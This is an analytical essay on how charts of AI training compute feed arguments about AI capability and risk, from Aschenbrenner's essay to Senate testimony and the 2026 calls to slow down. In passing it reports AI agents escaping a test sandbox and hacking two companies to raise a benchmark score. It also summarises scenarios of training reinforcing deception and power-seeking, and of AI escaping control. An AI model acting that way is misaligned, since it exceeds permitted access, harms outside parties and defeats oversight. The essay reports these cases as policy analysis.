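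He expects the companies to find one. They could have models generate their own training data or practise on problems until they solve them, much as DeepMind's AlphaGo first imitated human experts and then improved by playing against itself. He also notes that deep learning has got past every earlier supposed wall. Still, he sees "a very real chance" that progress stalls, in which case language models might matter as much as the internet without leading to AGI.

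The data wall might not show up on his graph. Companies could keep buying chips and improving their methods, and effective compute would keep rising, while each further OOM added less ability. The labels beside the line would then become wrong even though the line stayed straight.

Near the end of the chapter he says that "the error bars are large", and that unhobbling may stop at expert chatbots or the trends may break. In the last chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, he says he has almost certainly got important parts of the story wrong. These admissions are in tension with flat statements in the first chapter such as "We are on course for AGI by 2027". He seems to think AGI by 2027 is the single most likely outcome, with a wide spread of possibilities around it.

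In an addendum, he explains why he puts so much of his probability for AGI on this decade. Nobody knows how many OOMs AGI will take, so he spreads his uncertainty over OOMs instead of years. He expects more than 10 OOMs of effective compute in the 2020s, compared with 1 to 1.5 OOMs per decade from Moore's law at its best. Much of this rise can happen only once, because spending on a single cluster cannot grow far beyond a trillion dollars and designers can specialise chips for AI only so far. So although he tells readers to trust straight lines, he expects this one to flatten after the early 2030s, when progress becomes a "slow slog". He thinks AGI may be a long way off if it hasn't arrived by then.

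### Does efficiency really multiply with compute?

Adding the two trends assumes that an efficiency gain is worth the same factor at every scale, but the footnotes suggest that it isn't. The saving from Chinchilla scaling is about threefold for a model the size of GPT-3 and greater for larger models, and the sixfold saving from a bundle of other improvements was measured in a small-scale comparison.

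Suppose a new method saves no compute on a small training run but 90% on a very large one. A developer doing small runs gains an extra OOM of effective compute from the method only by also buying enough chips for a very large run. There is no single right way to divide that OOM between the method and the chips. Someone who measures improvements in methods and growth in chips separately, then adds them, could count it twice or miss it.

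A defender of the sum can reply that a forecast only needs the total at the frontier. If methods save more compute at larger scales, small experiments understate the progress and Aschenbrenner's sum is too low. That seems right, but estimating the total at the frontier requires measurements from frontier-scale training, which the companies don't publish.

Researchers measure efficiency by how much less compute it now takes to match an old model, but Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on how much better a new model will be with the same compute. The two are equivalent if the saving still applies to models better than any in the comparison, which is plausible for many improvements but hard to check in advance.

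Even if the multiplication is sound, the efficiency figure is very uncertain. Aschenbrenner's range of 1 to 3 OOMs over four years works out to between 1.8-fold and 5.6-fold a year. The top of the range is 100 times the bottom, so the uncertainty is as large as the increase in training compute he considers very likely.

### The forecasts two years on

Within two months, Kannegieter (2024) argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the claim of imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Some of the forecasts can now be checked.

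| Forecast from June 2024 | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| 2 OOMs more training compute than GPT-4 by the end of 2027, perhaps 3 | 1.4 OOMs by July 2025 (Grok 4), and no larger known run since |
| About 2 OOMs of algorithmic efficiency over the same period | Developers disclose too little for a direct check |
| Models beat GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions, within a generation or two | Best score up from about 60% to 94.3% |
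| Models learn to think for much longer before answering | OpenAI's o1 followed within months, then several others |
| AI does the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | The deadline has not passed |
| The US government takes over the leading labs by 2027 or 2028 | Had not happened by May 2026 |

The half-OOM line for training compute puts the largest run at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶. By September 2026 the line had reached 1.2 × 10²⁷, above any known run, though an undisclosed one may have matched it. Reaching 2 OOMs by the end of 2027 would require a run about four times the size of Grok 4's, and reaching 3 OOMs would require one about forty times the size.

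*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a commentator's scorecard of evidence up to May 2026, rates most of the technical and infrastructure forecasts as correct or on course. It credits Aschenbrenner with seeing early that electricity would limit data centre construction in the United States and that natural gas would supply much of the power. The political forecasts did much worse. Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars for AI, no coalition of democracies had formed, and export controls on chips had loosened, though he had expected them to tighten.

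The scorecard calls his counting of OOMs "unusually well calibrated". That overstates the evidence, because calibration compares stated probabilities with how often things happen, and the essay gives few probabilities. The scorecard also notes that a close reader of the industry press could have made most of the infrastructure predictions. Those predictions are about inputs, so they lend little support to the labels beside the axis.

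Aschenbrenner's two most accurate capability forecasts were about GPQA and longer thinking. Longer thinking is a form of unhobbling, and it also contributed to the GPQA scores, since the model that scored 94.3% used extended reasoning. The best models have often not been the ones with the most training compute, and GPT-5 is probably an example. Aschenbrenner's overall forecast of rapid progress has held up better than the graph's account of where that progress would come from. This is a bigger problem for people who reproduce the graph alone than for him, because the chapter says unhobbling might contribute as much as everything included in the graph's line.

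### How the essay gets from AGI to danger

The first chapter contains little argument that more capable AI would be dangerous. It ends with the prediction that models will soon be smarter than people, and the reasons for worry come in later chapters.

In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner uses the same unit to argue that the line could suddenly steepen. If AI systems can do AI research, companies can run a great many of them. He multiplies tens of millions of chips by the number of words each can generate in an hour, sets half aside for experiments, and gets the equivalent of about 100 million human researchers. At the current rate, people would find 5 OOMs of efficiency in ten years. He thinks the automated researchers could find as much in one year and take AI from human level to far beyond it.

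The strongest objection, which Aschenbrenner discusses at length, is that researchers need chips to test ideas, and automated researchers would have no more chips than human ones do. His friend James Bradbury points out that academics far outnumber the researchers in AI companies but contribute less to progress at the frontier, plausibly because they lack compute. Aschenbrenner replies that academics often work on the wrong problems and don't know what company researchers know. He also says he assumes only that a million times more effort brings ten times more progress. This assumption leaves a lot of room for bottlenecks, but it is a judgement about systems that did not yet exist.

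A sudden jump matters for safety because developers control their models with RLHF, which depends on people being able to tell good behaviour from bad. *IIIc. Superalignment* describes a hypothetical system that writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented. A human rater would have no idea whether the code contains a security hole. The chapter then describes developers training a powerful model by trial and error to run a business and make money. Lying, fraud and seeking power can all be profitable, so training may reinforce them, and people who cannot follow what the model is doing cannot penalise that behaviour. If the intelligence explosion takes less than a year, the first serious failure might come from a system that is already running military equipment.

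He calls this problem solvable and says it is probably not the biggest risk. In a footnote he says he worries most about new weapons of mass destruction, destructive wars and dangers nobody has thought of, and that superintelligence might also let authoritarian governments stay in power indefinitely. *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that technology has steadily made destruction easier, and that squeezing a century's worth of research into a few years might put new biological weapons within reach of terrorists. A close race with China would make these dangers worse. He thinks the United States could delay for six months to make its systems safe and still be ahead if it had a two-year lead, but would almost certainly press on if its lead were only two months.

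Aschenbrenner's essay gives more specific reasons for expecting danger than "more compute means more danger". They depend on AGI arriving, on automated research speeding up progress, and on people lacking the methods or the time to respond. Readers who have seen his graph used as a warning may be surprised that he concludes from this argument that the United States should not pause, but should build data centres faster, guard its research secrets better and stay ahead.

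These chapters are many pages away from the graph. In the PDF of the essay, Aschenbrenner (2024) starts the first chapter on page 7, the intelligence explosion on page 46, the problem of control on page 105 and the race with China on page 126. The ten takeaways in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) begin with "Trust the trendlines", and later ones concern Chinese theft of research and national defence. Rose-Hulman's *Situational Awareness Chpt 1* (2024), a set of slides for a course at an American engineering college, is devoted to the first chapter. Aalborg University in Denmark required students to read parts of the chapter on the race with China, including the passage on why a lead matters for safety. These examples are too few to show what most readers saw, but the trend lines and the rivalry with China seem to have reached more people than the argument about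 losing control.

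## How have journalists and campaigners used these charts?

In eight articles, essays and campaign texts, most from between August 2023 and September 2026, journalists who write about the compute trend tend to explain carefully why more compute makes AI systems better (the capability step), but say little about why better systems would be dangerous (the risk step). Campaigners often go straight to the danger without mentioning compute. Four questions make the texts easier to compare: what figure for compute the author uses, whether the author argues for the capability step, whether they argue for the risk step, and what they want readers to think or do.

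### Danger in the last paragraph

In August 2023 TIME published *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (Henshall 2023). Will Henshall starts with Perceptron Mark I, a neural network from 1957 that learned to tell whether a card had a mark on its left or right side. Training it took about 700,000 operations, and training GPT-4 took an estimated 21 septillion (2.1 × 10²⁵). That rise of 19.5 orders of magnitude in 66 years averages about one doubling a year, half the pace since 2010.

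Henshall explains why more compute makes AI systems more capable. It lets them learn from more examples and model the relationships between variables in the data in finer detail. He also explains the roles of data and algorithms, and reports Epoch AI's finding that algorithmic improvements are equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. He then considers what might end the trend. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, expected companies to keep raising their spending until extra compute improved performance only slightly. Epoch AI researchers thought high-quality text might run out by 2026, while Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance that a shortage of data would interrupt progress at about 10%. The forecast that AI would keep improving very fast for at least the next few years has held up well.

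Henshall spends about 90 words on the danger, at the end. Before that, the only hint of it is a senator's remark that his constituents keep calling AI "scary". In the last paragraph Henshall writes that many experts are worried, and cites Amodei's warning to the Senate that AI could soon give many more people the knowledge to "wreak havoc". This is a real reason for the risk step, since it identifies who would do the harm and how AI would help them. But Henshall doesn't explain what a chatbot would offer that a good library doesn't, or whether safeguards could stop it from helping, and he leaves out the possibility of losing control of AI systems. He also gives no other support for the risk step to readers who distrust Amodei as the head of an AI company.

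The article isn't much use as evidence that AI is dangerous, but that doesn't make it a bad one. Henshall explains why progress will continue, as the headline leads readers to expect.

### What happened to the OOM count in a retelling

The American journal The New Atlantis retold Aschenbrenner's argument in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the first part of a three-part essay. The argument still centers on a predicted second jump of five orders of magnitude (OOMs) by 2027, matching the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. To illustrate the unit, the essay notes that a twelve-foot Tyrannosaurus is less than one OOM taller than a two-foot rooster.

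Most of the essay is about whether five more orders of magnitude are feasible. OpenAI, Oracle and two other firms had committed $500 billion over four years to Stargate, a data-centre project. Their yearly commitment is roughly a tenth of the trillion dollars a year that Aschenbrenner thinks AGI would require. The New Atlantis finds another tenfold increase in funding plausible, given the commercial and military interest. It also objects to the capability step on the grounds that computer scientists may have narrowed "general intelligence" to success on exams, programming problems and similar tests.

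The retelling changed Aschenbrenner's argument somewhat. It replaced his ranges for the earlier jump and the next one with a flat five OOMs each. It described effective compute as a measure of a system's "actual computational power", which sounds like the speed of the machine that runs GPT-4, whereas the original uses the term to describe training. It also gave "unhobbling" a more alarming meaning than Aschenbrenner's. In the retelling, developers have hobbled their chatbots, partly for safety, in ways that somebody could easily undo.

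The essay mentions Aschenbrenner's "grave concern" and recommends the maxim "forewarned is forearmed", because even an unlikely outcome deserves attention if it is dangerous enough. That reasoning is sound, but it requires some idea of how bad the outcome would be, and this first part only briefly mentions drone swarms that avoid countermeasures and chatbots that manipulate people. The title of the third part calls for stewardship of AI, so the series does address what people should do. But someone who reads only the first part, which contains the numbers, will come away thinking that AGI may arrive soon, without much idea of why that would be bad.

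### The same chart as good news

Human Progress, a website run by the libertarian Cato Institute, collects evidence that human life is improving. It has republished Our World in Data's chart of training compute with a few sentences of Our World in Data's text, and added no conclusion of its own. One of those sentences links compute to capability, describing how deep learning systems kept improving as their inputs grew. None of them mentions danger or recommends anything. Because the site is about progress, though, most readers will probably see the rising line as another improvement.

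The text also gives the usual six-month doubling time, then says that Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra used 100 million times as much compute as AlexNet, from 11 years earlier. This comparison is easy to misread, because doubling every six months for 11 years gives a factor of only about 4 million, but Gemini 1.0 Ultra was among the largest models of its time, not a typical notable one.

Globaia's *Artificial Intelligence Observatory*, an educational web page, presents a similar number alongside measures of harm and risk. It lists the cost of training one model ($388 million, a thousandfold increase in a decade), a count of more than 14,000 recorded AI incidents, and the odds that AI researchers give for human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Readers have to work out whether the first figure is related to the other two. Neither website argues for a connection between its number and AI risk,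 but Globaia's will probably worry readers and the other will probably reassure them because of what appears around the number.

### Compute as something to limit

The fullest argument comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) puts the training compute of leading models at 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. He writes that if everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds, they would need around a billion years to match it. His arithmetic is correct, since that range of compute would take about 200 million to 2 billion years.

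In the body of his essay, Aguirre qualifies the link between training compute and capability. He writes that more compute reliably improves scores on clearly defined measures, but that its effect on general abilities is harder to predict. He is still almost certain that larger models will have new and better abilities. In the executive summary, he leaves out this caveat and says that "scaling laws" connect compute to capability.

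He also lists the abilities that AI systems lacked and estimates how each is likely to reach human level. For reasoning, he gives a 95% chance that scaling up current techniques will be enough. For planning, he gives a 10% chance to scaling alone and 85% to scaling combined with other known techniques. For agency, the ability to pursue goals by taking actions, the figures are 5% and 90%. His estimates for most of the other abilities look more like those for planning than those for reasoning. So compute matters to his forecast, but much less than a reader of only the summary would think.

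Aguirre then argues at length that advanced AI is dangerous, naming risks specific enough for readers to dispute. A few companies could absorb most economic and political power. Automation could upend institutions faster than people can adapt. More people could get hold of weapons of mass destruction, and governments might go to war rather than let a rival develop advanced AI first. Finally, an AI system that improved itself could escape human control.

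He wants governments to require companies to measure and report their compute, and to impose hard caps on the amount used to train and run AI systems. He thinks the caps are enforceable because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. The essay treats the growth of compute as evidence that AI will become more capable, and its dependence on scarce chips as something governments can control. The argument for control requires only that nobody can build a dangerous system without a great deal of compute, not that capability rises smoothly with compute.

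That condition weakens over time. Aguirre notes that better algorithms can reduce the compute a system needs. If they halve it every nine months, as in the finding TIME reported, the same performance takes a tenth of the compute after two and a half years, and the cap would have to fall at the same rate to keep the same systems out of reach. Daniel Tan raised a related worry on the Effective Altruism Forum about PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the training of more powerful models. He thought its strategy assumed that stopping bigger training runs would stop AI from improving, when more and more of the gains were coming from inference compute. Aguirre's proposal partly deals with this because it would also cap the compute used to run systems.

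### Campaigns that leave compute out

ControlAI, a campaign group that briefs politicians about extinction risk, says its content has had more than 150 million views and that over 60 British parliamentarians support it. On its website, *Fighting to keep humanity in control*, the group argues that companies are racing to build superintelligence, meaning systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined, and that nobody has a method for controlling them. It concludes that building superintelligence would be catastrophic, and adds that leading scientists and the heads of AI companies warn of human extinction.

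This argument doesn't depend on how fast compute is growing, but it lacks a reason to think the companies will succeed and an estimate of when, which a trend could help provide. Rational Animations' *What if AI just keeps getting smarter*, a video made with ControlAI, partly fills this gap by following a timeline from today's chatbots to AI vastly smarter than all of humanity, which it then presents as an extinction risk.

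ControlAI thinks that telling people about the problem directly works. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* reports that most of the lawmakers and journalists the group reaches have never heard about the problem in plain terms, and it rejects the idea that the public needs sophisticated persuasion. This is a campaign's account of its own experience, with no comparison group, so it provides little evidence about whether a chart would have done better or worse.

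Other campaigners also define the problem by what AI could do. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met. It had over 50,000 signatories when the AI Safety Newsletter covered it in *Measuring Automation and Superintelligence*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, opens by listing three dangers: superintelligence with the wrong goals, instability between states, and misuse.

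Authors can sometimes argue from the speed of AI progress without saying much about danger. In June 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei opposed the plan in the New York Times. According to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*, he wrote that AI was advancing "too head-spinningly fast" and could fundamentally change the world within two years. The Quartz article quotes no compute figure and no specific harm. But Amodei didn't need to show that AI would be dangerous, because if nobody can predict what a technology will be like in ten years, that is a reason not to rule out laws about it for that long.

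### The 2026 calls to slow down

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that senior executives were among the signatories, whose number later reached 1,386. The statement asks only for the ability to slow down and, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, doesn't call for a stop or a pause.

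The statement gives no figure for compute. The signatories write that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. One signatory, Jasjeet Sekhon, mentions compute in a comment: "We have found a way to turn energy into compute, and compute into intelligence." Another, Dawn Song, cites her group's evaluations, in which AI agents found and exploited security flaws in real software.

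The letter's signatories describe the risk in a single clause, about losing the ability to understand or control AI, and don't say what would happen next. They may have left this out deliberately. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi would have preferred more explicit language about extinction but counts the omission among the letter's strengths, because people could sign without agreeing on how bad things might get. A compute chart has the same advantage, since people who fear terrorists and people who fear runaway AI can both point to it. The drawback is that neither the letter nor the chart gives people without these fears a reason to worry.

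A week before the statement, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said afterwards that companies might have to pace development so that society could adapt.

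The incident is one of two reasons for slowing down that Amodei (2026) gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The other is that AI now does much of the work of building its next generation, which he says has made progress drastically faster since about the summer. Neither reason is a compute trend. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei likewise illustrates the speed of progress with what models can do. He writes that four years earlier they could barely write a coherent line of code, and now they write most of the code at major AI companies.

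An incident like this supports the risk step as a compute chart can't, because the agents attacked those companies though nobody told them to. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That forecast assumes that capabilities will keep growing quickly while the agents' behaviour gets no better. So he still needs evidence about the rate of progress, and he gets it from automated research.

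He also explains why he didn't want to slow down in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. He thinks researchers would have learned little from the extra time, because models were then too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively. The compute line was already climbing steeply, but on his account that wasn't a good enough reason to stop.

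| Piece | Date | Figure for compute | Capability step | Risk step | What readers should think or do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henshall in TIME | August 2023 | 700,000 operations in 1957, 21 septillion for GPT-4 | Argued at length | One quotation at the end | Expect fast progress to continue |
| Aguirre | March 2025 | 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP for leading models | Argued, with caveats | Argued at length | Support caps on compute |
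| The New Atlantis | 2025 | Five OOMs of effective compute, then five more | Argued at length | Barely mentioned | Take early AGI seriously |
| Amodei's op-ed, as quoted by Quartz | June 2025 | None | Not argued | Not argued | Oppose a ten-year ban on state AI laws |
| Human Progress | Undated | 100 million-fold growth in 11 years | One sentence | Absent | Nothing |
| ControlAI | Undated | None | Not argued | Argued briefly | Keep humanity in control of AI |
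| *Pacing the Frontier* | July 2026 | None in the statement | Automated research instead of compute | One clause | Support tools for slowing down |
| Amodei | September 2026 | None among his reasons | Automated research instead of compute | Argued from an incident | Slow the pace of progress |

### Has the emphasis moved?

The evidence used in these arguments seems to have changed. The pieces from 2023 and early 2025 that make a case about progress rely on growth in inputs, while both calls from 2026 rely on what AI systems are doing. There are also good reasons to expect this change, since in 2023 nobody could point to AI agents breaking into companies, and few public estimates of training compute for the leading models have appeared since early 2025.

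Compute still matters in 2026, mostly as something to restrict. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to limit China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. In November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, this could mean waiting 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. Amodei also said Anthropic had delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. The speed limit and the delay restrict time rather than computing operations. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, wants to go much further. His test is whether an AI is "too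 powerful for humans to control".

However, eight hand-picked pieces are weak evidence of a general change. The selection alone could have produced the pattern, since most of the earlier pieces qualified because they discuss compute and the 2026 ones because they call for a slowdown. The 2026 texts also aren't independent, as Amodei took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the July statement. Even if they were independent, and half of all such texts relied on compute every year, there would be a one-in-four chance that neither of two randomly chosen texts did. The writers also differ, and a magazine journalist explaining AI to the public has more reason to describe how training works than AI company employees writing a short petition. ControlAI's argument never depended on compute, so it shows no shift.

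The best comparison would follow the same authors or publications over time. Amodei's writing comes closest to allowing this, but his June 2025 op-ed already argued from the speed of AI progress without citing a compute figure, at least in the passages Quartz quotes. A proper test would take every article about AI risk since 2018 from a fixed list of newspapers and campaign groups, and have readers who don't know the dates answer the same four questions about each. Adding PauseAI's proposals or the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* to the eight pieces might change the balance.

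## How have witnesses and official reports used them?

Witnesses before the US Senate usually give the growth of training compute as a number in their written statements. The charts appear in longer documents, such as a 2023 survey of AI risks that the State Department paid for. People who accept roughly the same rate of growth have asked governments for safety tests, public computers for universities, tighter export controls and more power stations.

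### The Senate hearing of July 2023

The "wreak havoc" warning that TIME quoted comes from a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 25 July 2023. The witnesses were Dario Amodei of Anthropic and two computer science professors, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) told the senators that the most important thing to understand about AI was how fast it was moving. He said one can roughly measure the "power or intelligence" of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips that train it by their speed and by the effectiveness of the training algorithms.

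He stated a growth rate for each factor, without a chart, and left the multiplication to the reader.

| Factor | Growth as Amodei gives it | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2 to 5 times a year | 2 to 5 |
| Speed of each chip | 2 times every one to two years | 1.4 to 2 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | about 2 times a year | 2 |
| All three together | "a staggering rate of progress" | 5.7 to 20 |

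The slow rates multiply to 2 × 1.41 × 2, or about 5.6-fold growth a year (0.75 OOMs), and the fast rates to 5 × 2 × 2, or 20-fold (1.3 OOMs). Aschenbrenner's later estimate for effective compute, 1 OOM a year, is in the middle of that range. Amodei asked the senators to make policy for the technology that would exist in two to three years. By then the product would have grown between about 32-fold (two years at the slow rate) and 8,000-fold (three years at the fast rate). His rates support the claim that AI would soon be very different, but they give little idea of how different.

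His figures, excluding the one for algorithms, imply that training compute grows 2.8- to 10-fold a year. Epoch AI's estimate of 4- to 5-fold is well within that range. He left out the growing length of training runs, though his wide range for chips could cover it.

The formula makes the capability step look easier than it is, because measuring a system's intelligence by the product of three inputs assumes that more inputs produce more intelligence. Amodei's evidence for that link was one example and his own experience since 2018, when he helped to document the trend at OpenAI. The example was that people in 2021 thought it absurd that an AI system could tell a good joke, but by 2023 chatbots often did. Amodei qualified the formula with "roughly", and his example is fair evidence that capability had risen. But it doesn't show that a system with twenty times the inputs is twenty times as intelligent,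 and it's unclear what that would mean.

### Anthropic's biology study

Amodei then told the senators why more capable systems could be dangerous, grouping the risks by time frame. Some, such as bias and misinformation, were already present. In the long term, people might fail to control autonomous systems, and this could threaten all of humanity. He focused on risks two to three years away, when AI might be good enough at science and engineering for people to use it to cause large-scale destruction.

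Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying one such misuse, the making of biological weapons. Some steps take specialised knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks, which helps protect the public from attacks. The researchers found that the AI systems of the time could fill in some of the harder steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw a substantial risk that, unless developers added safeguards, systems two to three years later would fill in all the missing pieces and enable many more people to carry out a large-scale attack.

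The study explains what would-be attackers lack and how an AI system might provide it, both of which the TIME article left out. Someone could accept that explanation without knowing how fast compute was growing, though the growth rate helps estimate when a system might be able to provide it.

The date is the weakest part of the argument. Amodei called it "a straightforward extrapolation", but his account of the study describes AI systems at a single point in time. He didn't say how many of the steps they could fill in, or how much better they did than earlier systems, so senators had no trend to extrapolate. The growth of chips and algorithms can't substitute for that trend, because nobody knew how much more of either AI systems would need to go from filling in some of the steps to filling in all of them. Amodei said he was describing the findings only very coarsely, which is understandable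 for research on biological weapons, and he offered senators a private briefing. He reported that officials who had already been briefed found the results disquieting, but anyone without a briefing had to rely on his account.

He asked Congress to protect the supply of AI chips and models from adversaries, to make new models pass safety tests, and to fund research on better tests. He warned that strict testing might slow AI development substantially and that this "may be a necessary outcome". In the same statement, he used the same growth to argue both for accepting a slowdown and for keeping the United States ahead. He thought controlling the supply chain would give the country enough breathing room to impose strict rules at home.

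### The senator who repeated the three factors

Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, had read the written statements before he spoke. In his opening remarks, he said that several witnesses expected the first of the severe biological dangers in about two years, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). He said it might take less time, since development had sped up "because of the quantity of chips, the speed of chips, the effectiveness of algorithms".

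Blumenthal repeated Amodei's three factors in the same order but left out the rates. Blumenthal also gave rapid growth in chips and algorithms as a reason to expect the danger even sooner than Amodei's two to three years, a conclusion Amodei hadn't drawn. Amodei's estimate already assumed that growth, so Blumenthal counted it twice.

Amodei described the biology study in his opening statement but not the three factors, so viewers who had not read his written testimony first heard about the factors from Blumenthal. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, later reprinted the senator's sentence in its *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*. BNN Bloomberg (2023) highlighted biological weapons and Amodei's description of the medium-term risks as an "alarming combination of imminence and severity".

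Blumenthal's remark is good evidence that he noticed the growth argument and found it useful for explaining why Congress should hurry, but only weak evidence that it changed his mind. Moments earlier, he had said he'd already concluded that the country needed a regulatory agency. He had held two earlier hearings on AI, and his constituents were already afraid of it. The written testimony also put the growth rates a page or two before a frightening account of biological weapons, so nobody can tell which impressed him, and a staff member may have drafted his remark. The growth argument also didn't convince him that a pause was realistic. He told the witnesses he didn't think one would happen, since AI companies were in a gold rush.

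Blumenthal's colleagues took up other subjects. Josh Hawley worried about a few corporations controlling the technology, Amy Klobuchar about fake election videos, and Marsha Blackburn about privacy and musicians' livelihoods. Hawley did ask about chips, but mainly because so much of the supply chain runs through Taiwan, which China might invade. This is a reason not to treat Blumenthal as typical, but it doesn't show that the growth argument failed to persuade the others, because senators often arrive with their questions prepared.

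Compute played a smaller part in the other two witnesses' testimony. Bengio told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the harm an AI system can do depends on four factors: who has access to it, whether it acts as people intend, its raw intellectual power, and how much it can affect the world. Compute contributes to intellectual power, along with algorithms and data, so a compute chart shows part of one factor. Governments can also act on the other three. Russell's central question was how people can keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves, which is difficult to answer however fast compute is growing.

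### Charts in reports for governments

In November 2023 the company Gladstone AI submitted *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories*, a 128-page report on AI and its risks. In it, Harris, Harris and Beall (2023) chart the training compute of notable systems since GPT-3, using Epoch AI's data, and put the growth at more than fourfold a year. The US State Department funded the survey with a grant, but according to a notice on the cover, the findings are the author's and don't necessarily reflect the department's views.

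The executive summary gives the whole argument in about a page: larger models trained with more compute and data are consistently more capable, and the compute behind the leading models grows fourfold each year. The next generation might then be so capable that weaponizing it would create risks like those of weapons of mass destruction. A later chapter of about 25 pages goes beyond the chart and makes a case for risk that is specific enough to dispute. It covers mass cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, accidents, and AI systems that pursue goals their developers never intended.

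The chart matters less to the timeline than its place near the front suggests, because Harris and colleagues also rely on concerns that researchers at leading AI companies had voiced publicly and privately. They thought it very likely that within three years AI systems would be able to do at least some of three things: carry out catastrophic malware attacks, help design biological weapons, and direct swarms of autonomous agents. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 somewhat resemble the last of these.

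They write that systems may become hard to control once their capabilities pass a "currently unknown" threshold. Nobody could mark even the approximate position of that threshold on the chart, which shows compute rather than capability. They also think that even if training runs stopped growing, better algorithms might eventually produce systems that together outdo the median person at almost everything. If so, the danger could remain after the line on the chart went flat.

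A second chart, in the chapter on risks, compares the training compute of the leading open-access models with that of the leading proprietary ones. This chart is more closely connected to danger because it bears on how soon others can obtain something like the best companies' models. According to the survey's summary, the lag is less than a year in some cases, and adapting a model as a weapon costs hundreds of dollars. If both figures are right, safeguards on a leading company's product may delay a determined attacker by only about a year. The chart supports this conclusion only to the extent that models with equal compute have equal abilities.

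Also in November 2023, governments at the Bletchley Park AI summit in England commissioned a scientific review, with Bengio as chair. The resulting *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) drew on 75 experts, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. One member of the writing group came from Epoch AI, which produced many of the compute charts.

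That interim report covers trends in compute, data and algorithms in its chapter on capabilities. It leaves open whether developers will keep adding resources rapidly and whether doing so would lead to rapid advances. This is more careful than a chart title saying that AI gets more powerful as compute increases. The report discusses risks in a separate chapter, which starts nearly twenty pages after the compute trends. They range from scams and fake media, which already cause harm, to AI-enabled biological attacks and society losing control of AI, whose likelihood researchers dispute.

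According to the executive summary, the disputes often come from different expectations about what society will do to limit the risks, how well those measures will work, and how rapidly AI will advance. The compute trend is evidence only about the last of these, and the experts disagreed widely even about that. Some thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely.

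The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, again chaired by Bengio, calls the policy problem an "evidence dilemma" because AI systems are improving rapidly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Faster growth makes both mistakes more likely, since it leaves less time for evidence to arrive and raises the chance that a rule written for this year's systems will suit next year's badly. People can therefore cite the same trend to support acting early or waiting, whichever they already favour.

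### Computers for universities

Ten months before Amodei's testimony, his co-founder Jack Clark gave the Senate a growth figure for a different purpose. Clark (2022) wrote in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* that the compute required for the largest experiments had increased more than 300,000-fold since the early 2010s. The figure, which he took from OpenAI's 2018 post, was out of date. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-3 had already used about 660,000 times as much compute as AlexNet.

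Clark's concern was the cost of training. Universities had carried out most large-scale AI experiments from the 1960s until 2010, but companies now produced the vast majority of them because training a leading model cost millions of dollars. Clark asked for a National AI Research Resource, a shared public computing facility for academic researchers. He also wanted more money for testing AI systems, with a larger role for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement agency.

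His argument does involve risk. Developers don't always know what their models can do. People outside OpenAI discovered that GPT-3 could write simple computer programs, and outside researchers found harmful biases in commercial facial recognition. If only a few companies can afford to build and study the largest models, fewer outsiders can make such discoveries. The argument requires only that large experiments are expensive, not that more capable systems are more dangerous. The growth figure supports it more directly than it supports Amodei's warning about biological weapons.

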